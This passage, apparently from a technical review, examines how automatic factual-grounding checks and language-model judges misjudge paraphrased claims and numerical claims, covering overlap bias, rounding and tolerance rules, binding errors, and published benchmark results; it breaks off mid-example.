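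Overlap also fails on short values. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) looked at values that models filled in from a conversation with a user. About 73% of the correct values appeared in the conversation almost word for word, but so did 51% of the invented ones. The models had often taken a real value from an unrelated part of the conversation. Many correct values did not appear in the conversation at all because the model had to derive them, for example by working out a date.

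### Godbole and Jia's similarity bins

Godbole and Jia tested whether checks make the errors they would make if they relied on wording. They grouped the 14 datasets by task, with six for summarisation, three for long-form question answering, three for verifying model responses, one for Wikipedia claims and one for text written from structured data. Within each group, they sorted the claims into five bins by ROUGE-2 precision and measured how often GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck were right about the supported and the unsupported claims in each bin.

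All five checks tended to reject more supported claims when overlap was low and accept more unsupported claims when it was high. The tendency to accept unsupported claims was strongest in summarisation and long-form question answering, where the checks caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. MiniCheck's training data pairs the same claim with both labels to discourage word matching, but this evidently didn't remove the pattern.

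Part of the trend may come from differences between datasets in the same group. AggreFact-CNN's summaries copy much of their wording from the news article, while AggreFact-XSum's condense an article into one sentence, mostly in new words. The error rates differ in the way a word-overlap bias predicts:

| Check | Dataset | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
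| GPT-4-turbo | AggreFact-CNN | 71% | 2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | AggreFact-XSum | 21% | 28% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | AggreFact-CNN | 70% | 6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | AggreFact-XSum | 25% | 28% |

However, a claim in AggreFact-CNN is a whole summary of about three sentences, and one mistake is easier to miss in a longer claim. The top summarisation bin probably contains many of these summaries, so length may explain some of the missed errors.

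Wrong labels could also exaggerate the trend. Suppose a check accepts 20% of unsupported claims and rejects 10% of supported ones, regardless of overlap, and annotators wrongly mark 2% of the supported claims as unsupported. In a bin of 1,000 claims, half of them unsupported, the check will appear to accept 21% of the unsupported claims. If only 50 of the 1,000 are unsupported, the annotators add 19 mislabelled claims to that group, and the apparent rate rises to 39%. Near-copies are probably supported more often than other claims, so this effect would be largest in the top bins. It could realistically affect AggreFact-CNN, where Seo and colleagues found mislabelled claims.

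### Does overlap cause the errors?

Even with perfect labels, grouping claims by overlap can't show that overlap causes the errors. A claim in new words often combines several passages or draws an inference, which may make it harder to verify regardless of its wording. A near-copied false claim often contains one small mistake, which any reader could miss.

An experiment with the four claims in the first table, or many sets like them, can separate these explanations. The two true claims state the same fact in different words, and each false claim changes one word of a true one. If overlap biases the check, it should accept fewer reworded claims, both true and false, so false rejections rise and false acceptances fall. If rewording only makes claims harder to verify, both kinds of error should rise.

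The reworded claims might still be harder to understand in themselves. An experimenter can control for this by keeping the claim and rewording the source. If the leaflet described the charge as the cost of "cashing in during the first four years", the reworded claim would become the near-copy. If the check then accepted the claim, it would be responding to the match between the two texts, since only the source has changed.

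Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, came close to this design by varying facts and wording separately. They used model-written summaries containing errors and versions that people had corrected with as few edits as possible. They also had GPT-4 reword summaries without changing the facts. A good check's score should rise after a correction and stay level after a rewording, but some checks' scores changed more after a rewording than after a correction.

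Negation caused particular trouble for MiniCheck and UniEval, another trained check. Both often gave a summary a lower score after GPT-4 reworded it with negatives, even though the meaning stayed the same. For example, one summary said that a student mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the rewrite said the student did not realise that the test was not on that day. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, was steadier and consistently scored the corrected summaries higher.

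Ramprasad and Wallace also showed that surface wording alone can change a score. They appended the phrase "the document discusses", which adds no facts, to each summary. This raised the trained checks' scores by about 0.1 to 0.15, roughly as much as correcting a real error. In one example, which they picked for its effect, the phrase raised MiniCheck's score for a claim about water from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual threshold of 0.5. The phrase need not occur in the source, so the experiment shows that the checks rely on surface features, but not that they rely on overlap with the source.

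The judge had a different weakness in that it relied partly on its own knowledge. It scored an unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was an ordinary article, and in 3.1% when the source contradicted well-known facts. A judge can therefore score paraphrases consistently and still fail to follow the source.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the rewording test on stories, court judgments and scientific papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its facts, and six checks scored the summaries before and after. AlignScore, an earlier trained check, gave much lower scores to legal summaries after GPT-4o paraphrased them. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's scores barely changed, except when statements were reworded as equivalent negations, where the scores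 changed most on legal text.

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B also showed the overlap trend in Godbole and Jia's bins. If rewording alone hardly affects its scores, it may reject low-overlap claims mainly because they are harder. The evidence for this is weak, because average scores can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions, and GPT-4o's paraphrases may have kept many of the original words.

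The comparison with AlignScore is also confounded by a difference in inputs. MiniCheck received the whole document, while the other checks received only the passages that a retrieval system ranked as most similar to each sentence. Rewording a sentence can change which passages are retrieved, so part of AlignScore's drop may have come from worse evidence.

### A verifier that names an error that isn't there

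Some checks explain their verdicts, which can make a false rejection easier to diagnose. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter verifier to match parts of the claim to parts of the source, reason step by step, and name one of six error types when it rejects a claim. One test case paired the claim "The policy was implemented to reduce emissions" with a source that described a regulation "enacted with the goal of lowering greenhouse gas output".

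SEVA rejected the claim even though the source supports it. The claim and the source share no word pairs, yet SEVA correctly matched "policy was implemented" to "regulation was enacted". However, it reported an error called scope inflation because "emissions" is broader than "greenhouse gas output". This is wrong because a regulation meant to cut greenhouse gases is meant to cut emissions, so the broader word makes the claim weaker. The broader word would be an error only if the claim were about all emissions.

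Yuan and colleagues blame the reward they used in reinforcement learning. The model earns points for naming an error type and for suggesting a fix when a claim is unsupported, but only for naming no error when the claim is supported. They argue that this gives the model more ways to earn points by rejecting a claim than by accepting it.

The published scoring rule supports a slightly different version of this explanation. The maximum score for the diagnosis is 1 for both kinds of claim. But if the model wrongly rejects a supported claim, it still gets 0.3, while if it wrongly accepts an unsupported claim and names no error, it gets nothing. The correct label earns another point with the same weight. If q is the probability that the claim is supported, the expected scores from these two parts are:

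accept: 2q

reject: 2(1 − q) + 0.3q

These are equal when q is about 0.54, so the model does best by rejecting any claim that it gives less than a 54% chance of being supported. Without the 0.3, the break-even point would be 50%. A further reward for well-placed confidence moves it to between 52% and 54%. The rule therefore slightly favours rejection.

The error rates also suggest that the reward caused only a small share of the false rejections. On ClearFacts, the corrected benchmark, SEVA rejected 31.8% of supported claims before reinforcement learning and 35.9% afterwards, so the reward stage added about 4 of the 36 points. The share of unsupported claims it accepted fell from 38.5% to 25.4%. The 4-point increase is uncertain because 28% of the earlier model's outputs were not in a valid format, which may have affected the comparison. Retraining the model without the 0.3 would test the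 reward's effect directly.

Most of the problem probably came from the base model or the first stage of training, which used about 5,000 examples annotated by GPT-4o-mini. Incorrect labels can train a model to reject synonyms. For example, *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes a detector of errors in Sinhala-to-English translations that does not reliably accept "said" for "stated". The method used to label its training data had marked some synonyms as hallucinations because they looked different from the reference wording. Checking the paraphrases in SEVA's training data by hand would show whether it was trained on similar mistakes.

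### What happens when a language model rewrites the claim?

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested how ordinary polishing affects verdicts. They used 788 claims from scientific papers, each paired with a table or figure that supports it and an altered version that refutes it. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the claims in five ways, including correcting grammar, improving fluency, making them more persuasive and making them more cautious. It also produced versions with one extra word, either a hedge such as "approximately" or a decorative word such as "noteworthy".

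Eleven open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, then judged every version ten times. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the share of "support" verdicts, with 50% as the dividing line. The verdict flip rate is the share of claims whose verdict changes after rewriting. The table gives the range of this rate across the models and the share of human judgements that the rewrite kept the meaning.

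| Rewrite | Flips, supporting evidence | Flips, refuting evidence | Judged to keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar corrected | 2.9–11.3% | 5.7–12.3% | not rated |
| Fluency improved | 3.2–11.6% | 6.5–16.8% | not rated |
| More persuasive | 5.2–14.8% | 8.6–16.7% | 74.5% |
| More cautious | 4.2–15.4% | 7.7–16.1% | 78.1% |
| One hedge added | 2.4–11.4% | 5.5–12.7% | 84.5% |
| One decorative word added | 3.0–12.8% | 5.1–11.7% | 90.0% |

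Most models' accuracy didn't change significantly when the claims were worded more cautiously. The largest significant drop was in InternVL3-8B, which judged 20.8% of the original claims correctly against both pieces of evidence, but only 13.5% of the cautious versions. Wu and colleagues say accuracy was generally stable because most models gave nearly the same answer in all ten runs, so small shifts in confidence rarely crossed 50%.

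Changed verdicts can also cancel each other out, leaving accuracy about the same. Cautious rewriting changed Qwen3-VL-8B's verdict on 13.5% of claims with supporting evidence and 11.8% with refuting evidence, but its accuracy on both pieces of evidence together did not change significantly (51.6% to 54.3%).

Some of these flips would have happened without any rewriting, because the ten verdicts are random samples. If a model labels a claim as supported in 60% of runs on average, two sets of ten runs on the same wording will disagree more than a quarter of the time. Only the flips above this background rate reflect sensitivity to wording.

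The effect on confidence scores was more consistent. Cautious rewriting raised the average confidence of all eleven models by 2 to 6 points when the evidence supported the claim and by 2 to 9 points when it refuted it, so the models became more willing to accept cautious claims in general. Grammar and fluency edits had little consistent effect. Because the evidence was a table or figure, the study measures sensitivity to wording and provides little evidence about overlap with a source text.

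### When do two claims mean the same?

Higher confidence in cautious claims may be correct, because a hedge can make a claim easier to support. Under Wu and colleagues' labelling rules, the meaning has changed if any possible evidence could support one version but not the other. Adding "approximately" to "20% better" counts as a change, since a result of 19% could support the new claim but not the old one. Calling a method "fantastic" doesn't count, because no evidence could settle whether it is.

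The rules treat "arguably" as harmless, but their example, which replaces "consistently outperforms" with "arguably outperforms", conflicts with their own test. A method that wins on four out of five datasets arguably outperforms its rival, but not consistently. The replacement also turns an assertion into a suggestion, which matters a great deal when a claim is about a guarantee.

Four researchers applied the rules to 282 claims. They judged that 81.8% of the rewrites kept the meaning, but individual annotators reported a change in 4.7% to 32.7% of cases. For the two hedging conditions, Wu and colleagues had first excluded rewrites with a hedge next to a number or comparison, so the full set probably contains more changes in meaning. When they repeated the main analysis for one model without those rewrites, the rise in confidence remained.

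Rewrites used in a grounding test must keep the original claim's label, supported or unsupported, but they don't need to keep its exact meaning. For example, a source that reports 20% supports both "20%" and "approximately 20%". If the source reports 19%, however, "20%" is unsupported, and adding "approximately" may make it supported. Test builders therefore need to label each rewrite against the source as well as compare it with the original claim.

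### Entailment models and current judges

Earlier evidence also shows that entailment classifiers can change their predictions when text is paraphrased. Verma, Lal and Van Durme (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, built 1,126 pairs of original and paraphrased examples. Models at the time changed their predictions on 8% to 16% of the pairs.

Recent judges seem less affected by rewording, although the tests involve different tasks. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had to find the step at which an AI agent had gone wrong. When another model reworded the agent's reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, both within the margin of error. These are net changes, so some correct answers could have become wrong while a similar number of wrong ones became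 correct.

*JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges by rewording their instructions but not the material they judged. On 250 factuality items, nine of the judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had consistency rates between 89% and 98%. Neither study tests whether a current judge still accepts a supported claim after someone rewords it.

### How to test a check with paraphrases

Developers can run that test on their own documents:

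1. Take about 100 supported claims and write four rewrites of each, from light edits to complete rewording. Include some equivalent negations, which several trained checks handle badly.
2. Have two people confirm, without seeing the check's verdicts, that the source supports each rewrite. Report disputed rewrites separately.
3. Change one word in each original claim and in each rewrite to make it unsupported, and have the same people confirm the new label.
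4. Run the check on every claim, and run it again on the originals to measure how often verdicts change by chance.

Language models can write most of this material. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase a correct answer and then add more and more errors to the paraphrase, so the correct and incorrect versions had a similar style. Two evaluators compared 100 of these answers with a human expert's versions, without knowing which was which, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. The method tests checks that compare an answer with a reference answer, but it would also work for checks that compare an answer with a source.

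An automatic filter can help find rewrites that changed the meaning. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) points out that such filters can themselves be tested on known changes. The one-word alterations from step 3 can serve as these tests. A filter that treats "before year 5" and "after year 5" as equivalent can't replace the human check.

The flip rate for supported claims is:

flip rate = rewrites whose verdict differs from the original claim's verdict ÷ all rewrites

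Suppose a check accepts 90 of 100 supported claims. It then rejects 36 of the 360 rewrites of those 90 claims and accepts 8 of the 40 rewrites of the other 10. The verdict changes for 44 of 400 rewrites, a flip rate of 11%. Because 8 of those changes correct a false rejection, the false rejection rate rises by only 7 points, from 10% for the originals to 17% for the rewrites (68 of 400). If 3% of verdicts change when the check is simply run again on the same text, wording accounts for roughly 8 of the 11 points in the flip rate.

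A low flip rate doesn't make a check accurate, since a check that accepts every claim never flips. Such a check also wrongly accepts the unsupported versions, so testing on them reveals the problem. These versions also help explain a check's errors. If it accepts fewer supported and fewer unsupported claims as overlap falls, it is probably biased towards shared wording. If it rejects more supported claims and accepts more unsupported ones, the rewrites are probably just harder to judge.

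If wording does change many verdicts, averaging the scores of several paraphrases may help. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, did this for multiple-choice questions and found that the results were more stable when the wording changed. They also tried using the least favourable score, which is more cautious but makes the result depend on the worst paraphrase. A grounding check could also average its scores for a claim, though this would require several extra calls. Averaging would reduce errors that depend on a particular phrasing, but not a mistake like SEVA's if the check makes it in every wording.

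## When does a source support a number?

Writers paraphrase numbers as well as words. The savings leaflet's 3% surrender charge can become "three per cent", "£30 on every £1,000" or "under 5%", all of which the leaflet supports. Evaluators who haven't decided which numerical claims count as supported will count disagreements about rounding as errors in the check.

One way to settle most cases is to treat each number as a set of values, as Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *TABVER*, do in a system that checks claims against tables. "Over 4%" covers every value above 4. Let S be the values that the source allows and C the values that the claim allows. In simplified form:

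- If all of S lies inside C, the source supports the claim.
- If S and C have no value in common, the source contradicts the claim.
- If only part of S lies inside C, the source leaves the claim open, which counts as unsupported.

A source that gives 4.2% therefore supports "over 4%", but a source that gives "over 4%" doesn't support "4.2%".

### Words, units and scales

The strictest rule, literal matching, requires a number to be written with the same characters in the output and the source, so it rejects "three per cent" for 3%. In *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026), literal matching rejected 33 of 153 financial calculations that the sources supported. A looser rule, which only required each value to appear at the cited place, accepted 31 of those 33.

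A source still supports a number that has been converted correctly. *ScientistOne* (2026), an automated research system, accounts for conversions between percentages and fractions, and between milliseconds and seconds, when it compares numbers. Converting pounds to dollars requires an exchange rate, so the source has to supply one.

People often confuse percentage points with percent when comparing rates. The leaflet's illustrated rate of 4.2% is 2.7 percentage points, or 180%, higher than the guaranteed rate of 1.5%. Calling it "2.7% higher" is wrong because that would make the illustrated rate only 1.54%.

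### Rounding

Most published measurements are rounded, and the last digit shown indicates their precision. Under the half-unit rule, a figure covers every value within half a unit of its last digit. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) applies this rule to check research papers against their own tables. To support a claim that one method is 8.4 times as fast as another, the table must give a ratio between 8.35 and 8.45.

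A source that puts a country's growth at 5.7% supports "6%", which covers 5.5% to 6.5%, but not "6.0%", which covers only 5.95% to 6.05%. Software that converts both to the number 6 removes this difference. A source that gives 6% doesn't support "5.7%", because rounding can't be reversed.

Numbers that end in zeros are harder to check because the zeros may be exact or rounded. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) describes a claim that a company's borrowing facility had increased to $750 million. The evidence showed $460 million drawn and $269.2 million available, a total of $729.2 million. The claim fails if the writer rounded to the nearest 10 million, since "750" then covers 745 to 755, but passes if the writer rounded to the nearest 50 million, which covers 725 to 775. Saha and colleagues consider the claim supported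 and call the model that rejected it too strict. But the gap may not come from rounding, because the drawn and available amounts need not add up to a facility's limit.

Aly and Vlachos point out that readers interpret round numbers more loosely. If a footballer scored 101 goals, many people would accept "100 goals", but fewer would accept "101 goals" for a footballer who scored 100. Readers also expect more precision from a scientific article than from a social media post.

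The half-unit rule is unsuitable for figures that must match exactly, such as contract terms, drug doses and legal limits. It would let the leaflet's guaranteed 1.5% become "a guaranteed 2%", and a customer who relied on that would earn a quarter less interest than they expected.

### "About", ranges and bounds

"About" widens the set of values that a claim covers, but there is no fixed rule for how much. Ranges and bounds are more definite. If the leaflet put the illustrated rate between 4% and 5%, it would support "over 3%" and "between 3% and 6%", but not "4.2%". A bound can be supported and still mislead. "The surrender charge is under 50%" follows from the leaflet, but it suggests a charge much larger than the leaflet's 3%.

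A plain number can also act as a bound, especially in a condition. In one of Aly and Vlachos's examples, "Everybody who scored 2 goals received a bonus" also covers a player who scored 5.

Aly and Vlachos tested how three systems handle such changes. They took 91 supported claims from *FEVEROUS*, the collection of claims checked against Wikipedia, and made 17 variants of the numeral in each. TabVer, their own system, builds a step-by-step proof, and Binder turns the claim into database queries. The third is a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to give only a verdict. The table shows how often each system accepted a variant after correctly accepting the original claim.

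| Change to the number | Verdict-only model | Binder | TabVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 63.4% | 57.7% | 36.3% |
| Add or subtract 10% | 37.8% | 38.4% | 26.3% |
| Round it | 33.3% | 47.4% | 30.3% |
| Round it and add "about" or a similar word | 40.6% | 56.4% | 57.0% |
| Add a false bound, such as "at most 10" for 12 | 32.9% | 53.8% | 31.8% |
| Add a true bound, such as "at most 15" for 12 | 37.8% | 78.8% | 49.1% |

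The *FEVEROUS* guidelines required annotators to refute a claim if it gave a number without a word like "about" and that number didn't match the source exactly. By that rule, accepting any claim in the first two rows is an error, and so is accepting any claim in the third row unless rounding left its number unchanged. The verdict-only model accepted nearly two thirds of the claims whose number had been increased by 1.

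Adding "about" to rounded numbers raised acceptance by 27 points for TabVer, 9 for Binder and 7 for the verdict-only model. TabVer still rejected 43% of the "about" claims. Some of those rejections may be right, because one of the rounding methods keeps only one non-zero digit and turns 1,480 into "about 1,000". Rejecting a true bound is more clearly an error, and the verdict-only model rejected 62% of them. Each variant had at most 91 claims, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

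### Sums, differences and ratios

Rounding errors grow when a claim combines several rounded figures. He and colleagues give the example of a gain of 21.8 points, calculated as 79.1 − 57.3. Each score is known only to within 0.05, so the difference is known only to within 0.1:

smallest difference: 79.05 − 57.35 = 21.7

largest difference: 79.15 − 57.25 = 21.9

The claim "21.8" covers only 21.75 to 21.85, so the source neither confirms nor contradicts it. The tool by He and colleagues returns "inconclusive" in such cases. Of the 14 claims it couldn't decide, seven agreed with every printed number but were too precise for the table to confirm.

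If h₁ and h₂ are the half-units of two figures x and y, the largest possible errors are:

error in x + y or x − y = h₁ + h₂

relative error in x ÷ y ≈ h₁/x + h₂/y

The second formula means that ratios of small printed figures are the least certain. The paper that claimed a speed-up of 8.4 times gave training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1 in its table. Their ratio is between 8.660 and 8.662, so rounding can't explain the claim, and its authors confirmed the error. Had the table given the same times in thousands, as 5.1 and 0.6, the ratio could have been anything from 7.8 to 9.4, and nobody could have refuted the claim from the table.

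Percentage changes are sensitive for the same reason. *KAHAN* (Yang, Deng and Kan, 2025), which describes a system that writes market reports from tables, shows the yield on two-year US government bonds rising from 3.85% to 4.00%, a change of 0.15 percentage points, or 3.9%. If both yields are rounded, the true percentage change could be from 3.6% to 4.2%.

How much a rounding difference matters depends on who made the claim. A paper that prints scores of 57.3 and 79.1 may correctly report a gain of 21.9 points if the gain was calculated from unrounded scores. A language model given only the printed scores should write "21.8", so "21.9" is an arithmetic mistake. Evaluators can therefore recalculate model-written claims from the printed figures and expect the results to match.

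They also have to do the right calculation. One of Saha and colleagues' examples is the claim that reused or recycled water made up 55.82% of a mining company's operational water use across all years. Calculating the percentage from the table's seven-year totals gives 55.82%, while averaging the seven yearly percentages gives 55.76%. "Across all years" fits the first calculation better. Either calculation would support a claim of 56%.

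### Tolerance rules in use

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a protocol that checks numbers just before an application displays them. The language model links each number to a data record, which holds the entity, the indicator, the year, the value and the unit. A program then marks the number as verified if it passes at least one of the policies that the application allows. If x is the displayed number and v the recorded one, the policies are:

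- **Exact:** x = v
- **Rounded:** x and v are equal after rounding both to d decimal places
- **Alias:** x × s = v for some permitted scale s, such as 1,000
- **Tolerance:** x differs from v by no more than max(δ, ρ|v|), and the text includes a word such as "about"

Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a relative one. Solatorio suggests that data providers might require exact equality for drug doses, allow rounding to one decimal place for economic growth, and permit "about" in journalism. Fewer numbers pass a stricter policy, and any that do would also pass a looser one.

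The rounded policy rounds both numbers, so it can accept one displayed figure and reject another that is closer to the source. With whole-number rounding, a displayed 6.4 matches a recorded 5.7 because both become 6, but a displayed 5.4 doesn't match because it becomes 5. Rounding only the source's figure, to the precision of the claim, avoids this.

Prompts for language models set looser or stranger limits. One of Saha and colleagues' prompts allows "5" for 4.8. Another defines "about 5" as 4.8 to 6.2, so 6.2 passes but 4.7 fails. In *DailyReport*, a benchmark for search agents, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tell the judge to accept rounding only if the two numbers have different digit counts. The judge should accept 100 for 100.1 but not 110 for 100. The rule also excludes "1,500" for 1,480, an ordinary rounding, because both numbers have four digits.

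In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) have agents repeat published cancer studies. They count a number as reproduced if it is within 5% of the published value and as close if it is within 10%. These tolerances are reasonable when registry data have changed since publication, but a grounding check that allowed a 5% difference would accept 84% when the source has 80%.

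Solatorio's running example shows how far these rules differ. The source puts the Philippines' 2024 economic growth at 5.7%, and the claim puts it at 6%.

| Rule | Verdict on "6%" |
|---|---|
| Proof-Carrying Numbers, exact | Reject |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers, rounded to a whole number | Accept |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers, rounded to one decimal place | Reject |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers, alias | Reject |
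| Proof-Carrying Numbers, tolerance | Reject, because "about" is missing |
| Prompt that accepts 4.8 as "5" | Probably accept |
| Prompt that compares digit counts | Accept |
| Relative error of up to 5% | Close, but not reproduced (5.3% off) |
| *FEVEROUS* guideline | Reject |

Solatorio introduces this pair of numbers as an example of a hallucination and later shows that it passes under whole-number rounding. Whether accepting "6%" counts as a false acceptance therefore depends on the rule used.

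A generous tolerance can make a check miss false claims. He et al. altered the evidence for 24 claims of the form "A scores higher than B" so that each claim became false. The scores had two decimal places. With a tolerance of half a unit in the last place (0.005), their tool caught all 24 errors and raised no false alarms on the unaltered tables. With a tolerance of 0.02, it caught only the six errors made by swapping two values. Saha et al. consider it too strict to treat 0.94 and 0.93 as different. Ignoring that difference may suit a claim that two methods perform similarly, but not a claim that one beats the other.

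### Binding

A number can match the source exactly and still refer to the wrong thing. The leaflet gives 4.2% as the illustrated rate, so "The guaranteed rate is 4.2%" is unsupported under any numerical tolerance. What a number refers to is called its binding. *NumTrace* (2026), an audit of financial analyst agents, lists the five parts of a binding as entity, concept, period, unit and scope. For the leaflet's 4.2%, the entity is the policy, the concept (or quantity) is the illustrated rate, the period is one year, the unit is per cent, and the scope includes bonuses that are not guaranteed. "The illustrated rate is 4.2% a year before bonuses" is unsupported because its scope is wrong, even though the other four parts are correct.

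Tables make binding errors easy, because the same number can appear in several places. In Yang and colleagues' market data, the S&P 500 share index closed at 3922 on 20 March 2023. Its opening value and lowest value that day were both 3917, as was the previous trading day's close. The claim "The S&P 500 closed at 3917 on 20 March" is therefore false, even though 3917 appears three times in the table. A check that only looks for the number in the table would miss the error, and so would a check with a 1% tolerance, because the error is only 0.13%.

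Yang and colleagues check their reports by splitting them into atomic facts and comparing these with figures computed by scripts. Such a comparison has to match the entity as well as the value, because otherwise a report could attribute one index's gain to another and still pass. Scope matters just as much in the water example. The same table lists reused water as 55.82% of the water used in all operations but 74.81% of the water used in mining operations.

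Proof-Carrying Numbers links each number to a record, but it compares only the values. Suppose a model wrote "a guaranteed 4.2%" and linked the number to the record for the illustrated rate. The program would mark 4.2% as verified even though that rate is not guaranteed. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark as proof that the whole statement is true.

### A labelling rule

Evaluators could label numerical claims with the following steps. The 5% in step 4 is a convention, and they can change it as long as they set the value before scoring any check.

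1. Compare the binding first. If the entity, quantity, period, unit or scope differs from the source's, label the claim unsupported. Correct unit conversions don't count as differences.
2. For contract terms, doses and legal limits, require the exact value unless the claim contains "about" or a bound. "The illustrated rate is 4%" is then unsupported.
3. For measurements, round the source's figure to the precision of the claim and require a match. If trailing zeros make the precision unclear, mark the claim as ambiguous.
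4. For "about", allow a difference of 5% of the source's figure. For measurements, allow half a unit if that is more. "The illustrated rate is about 4%" is then supported.
5. For ranges and bounds, require every value that the source allows to lie within the claim's range.
6. For derived figures, recalculate from the printed numbers, round once at the end, and apply the steps above. If the claim's author had more precise data than the source shows, mark the claim as ambiguous when rounding could explain the difference.

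## How often do checks get numbers wrong, and what reduces the errors?

Checks usually catch a number that is far off. They do worse when the number is off by only a few per cent, when they have to calculate it, or when it appears in the source but refers to something else.

### Editing the numbers in true claims

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, measured errors in both directions by editing claims that fact-checkers had rated. They started from 260 true claims and made six kinds of edit, three of which have both a true and a false version. They then gave language models each claim with its evidence and asked whether the claim was true or false.

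| Edit | Version that stays true | Version that becomes false | True claims edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "12" becomes "twelve" | The number goes up by 10% and appears in words | 213 |
| Rounding | "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1000 dollars" | The number changes by 40% to 50% before rounding | 170 |
| Range | "25 percent" becomes "between 20 and 30 percent" | It becomes "between 30 and 40 percent" | 188 |
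| Random number | None | "100,000" becomes "423,823" | 213 |
| Minus sign | None | "4%" becomes "-4%" | 51 |
| Masking | None | Hash signs replace the digits | 213 |

The next table gives the error rates of six models that had instructions but no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original true claims rejected | True ranges rejected | False ranges accepted | Correct numbers in words rejected | Wrong numbers in words accepted |
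|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 45% | 9% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 20% | 25% | 7% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 27% | 8% | 23% | 14% |
| o3 | 24% | 22% | 9% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 56% | 7% | 20% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 30% | 18% | 14% | 31% |

GPT-4o accepted 80% of the 260 true claims in their original form, but only 55% of the 188 restated as ranges. The other 72 claims had no range version. Even if GPT-4o accepted all 72, it must have accepted at least 136 of the 188 originals, or 72%, to reach its total of 208. Restating the number as a range therefore lowered acceptance by at least 17 points. GPT-4o accepted 69% of the 170 rounded claims, 11 points below its rate for all the originals, but it could have accepted as few as 69% of those same 170 claims in their original form, so rounding may not have lowered acceptance.

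Writing numbers as words did little harm in itself. GPT-4o accepted 80% of true claims whether the numbers were in digits or in words. It accepted 27% of claims with a wrong number in words and 9% of those with a random number in digits, probably because the wrong numbers in words were only 10% too high, while most random replacements were much further off. In one case, New York received about $12,000 in federal aid per Covid case according to the evidence, but $13,200 according to the edited claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, called the claim essentially true.

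The results for minus signs and masking are harder to interpret. GPT-5 accepted 67% of the claims with an added minus sign, but only 51 claims had this edit, and the models' written reasoning often treated the sign as a typo.

A masked claim has hash signs in place of its number, so it states no number and calling it "false" is debatable. A grounding check should probably flag it, since no source can support a missing figure. But these models could answer only "true" or "false", and the basic prompt did not mention hash signs. They accepted 74% to 89% of the masked claims, often after filling in the number from the evidence. Those acceptances show how the models treat an incomplete sentence, so they don't belong in a false acceptance rate for wrong numbers.

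The models may also have been correct to reject some of the original claims. The fact-checkers judged whether the claims were true, and Aarnes and Setty removed the fact-checkers' summaries from the evidence so that the models couldn't copy the verdict. The remaining evidence may not always have supported the claim.

### Do examples in the prompt help?

Aarnes and Setty also tried warning the models in the prompt that numbers in the claim and the evidence might differ. The prompt included one example of each kind of edit, such as a claim that Canada had about 45 million people when the evidence put the figure at 40.5 million. All four models tested with this prompt accepted fewer wrong numbers, but three of them also rejected true claims clearly more often.

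All six examples had the label "false", so the prompt may mainly have made the models stricter. Balanced accuracy on the true and false versions of the same claims helps to separate strictness from skill:

| Model and edit | False versions accepted | True versions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, words | 41% → 26% | 14% → 27% | 72% → 73% |
| Qwen3-32B, ranges | 20% → 11% | 38% → 56% | 71% → 67% |
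| Gemini 2.5 Flash, words | 16% → 15% | 20% → 18% | 82% → 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranges | 7% → 5% | 56% → 47% | 68% → 74% |

Qwen3-32B made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, while Gemini made fewer of both on ranges. Adding a correct range to the examples would show whether a more balanced prompt can reduce both kinds of error in other models too.

Ordinary examples can make a model more lenient. Adding one true and one false example to the prompt raised the share of wrong numbers written as words that Llama 3.3 70B accepted from 31% to 54%. The true example may have contributed, because its claim doesn't match the printed excerpt of its evidence. The claim describes a pension fund that has a quarter of a billion dollars and needs $1.2 billion, which makes it about 21% funded, but the excerpt gives 31.4%.

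The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 and o3 handled ranges much better than GPT-4o, so the older models' error rates are a poor guide to those of current judges. GPT-5 still accepted about one in seven of the numbers that were 10% too high.

### Prices and arithmetic

A small trained verifier can do well on general text and still fail at arithmetic. In *Paladin-mini*, Ivry and Nahum (2025) tested Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the four categories of claim in the Qualifire grounding benchmark. Its balanced accuracy was 84% on general claims, 93% on logical claims and 90% on times and dates, but 46% on prices and arithmetic. They describe the 46% as barely above chance, although guessing would score 50%.

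One of their examples describes a toy shop that sells LEGO sets for $80 and remote-control cars for $120, with 15% off for three or more items. The claim is that two sets and one car cost $238 after the discount. A checker has to take four steps:

1. Count the items: 2 + 1 = 3, so the discount applies.
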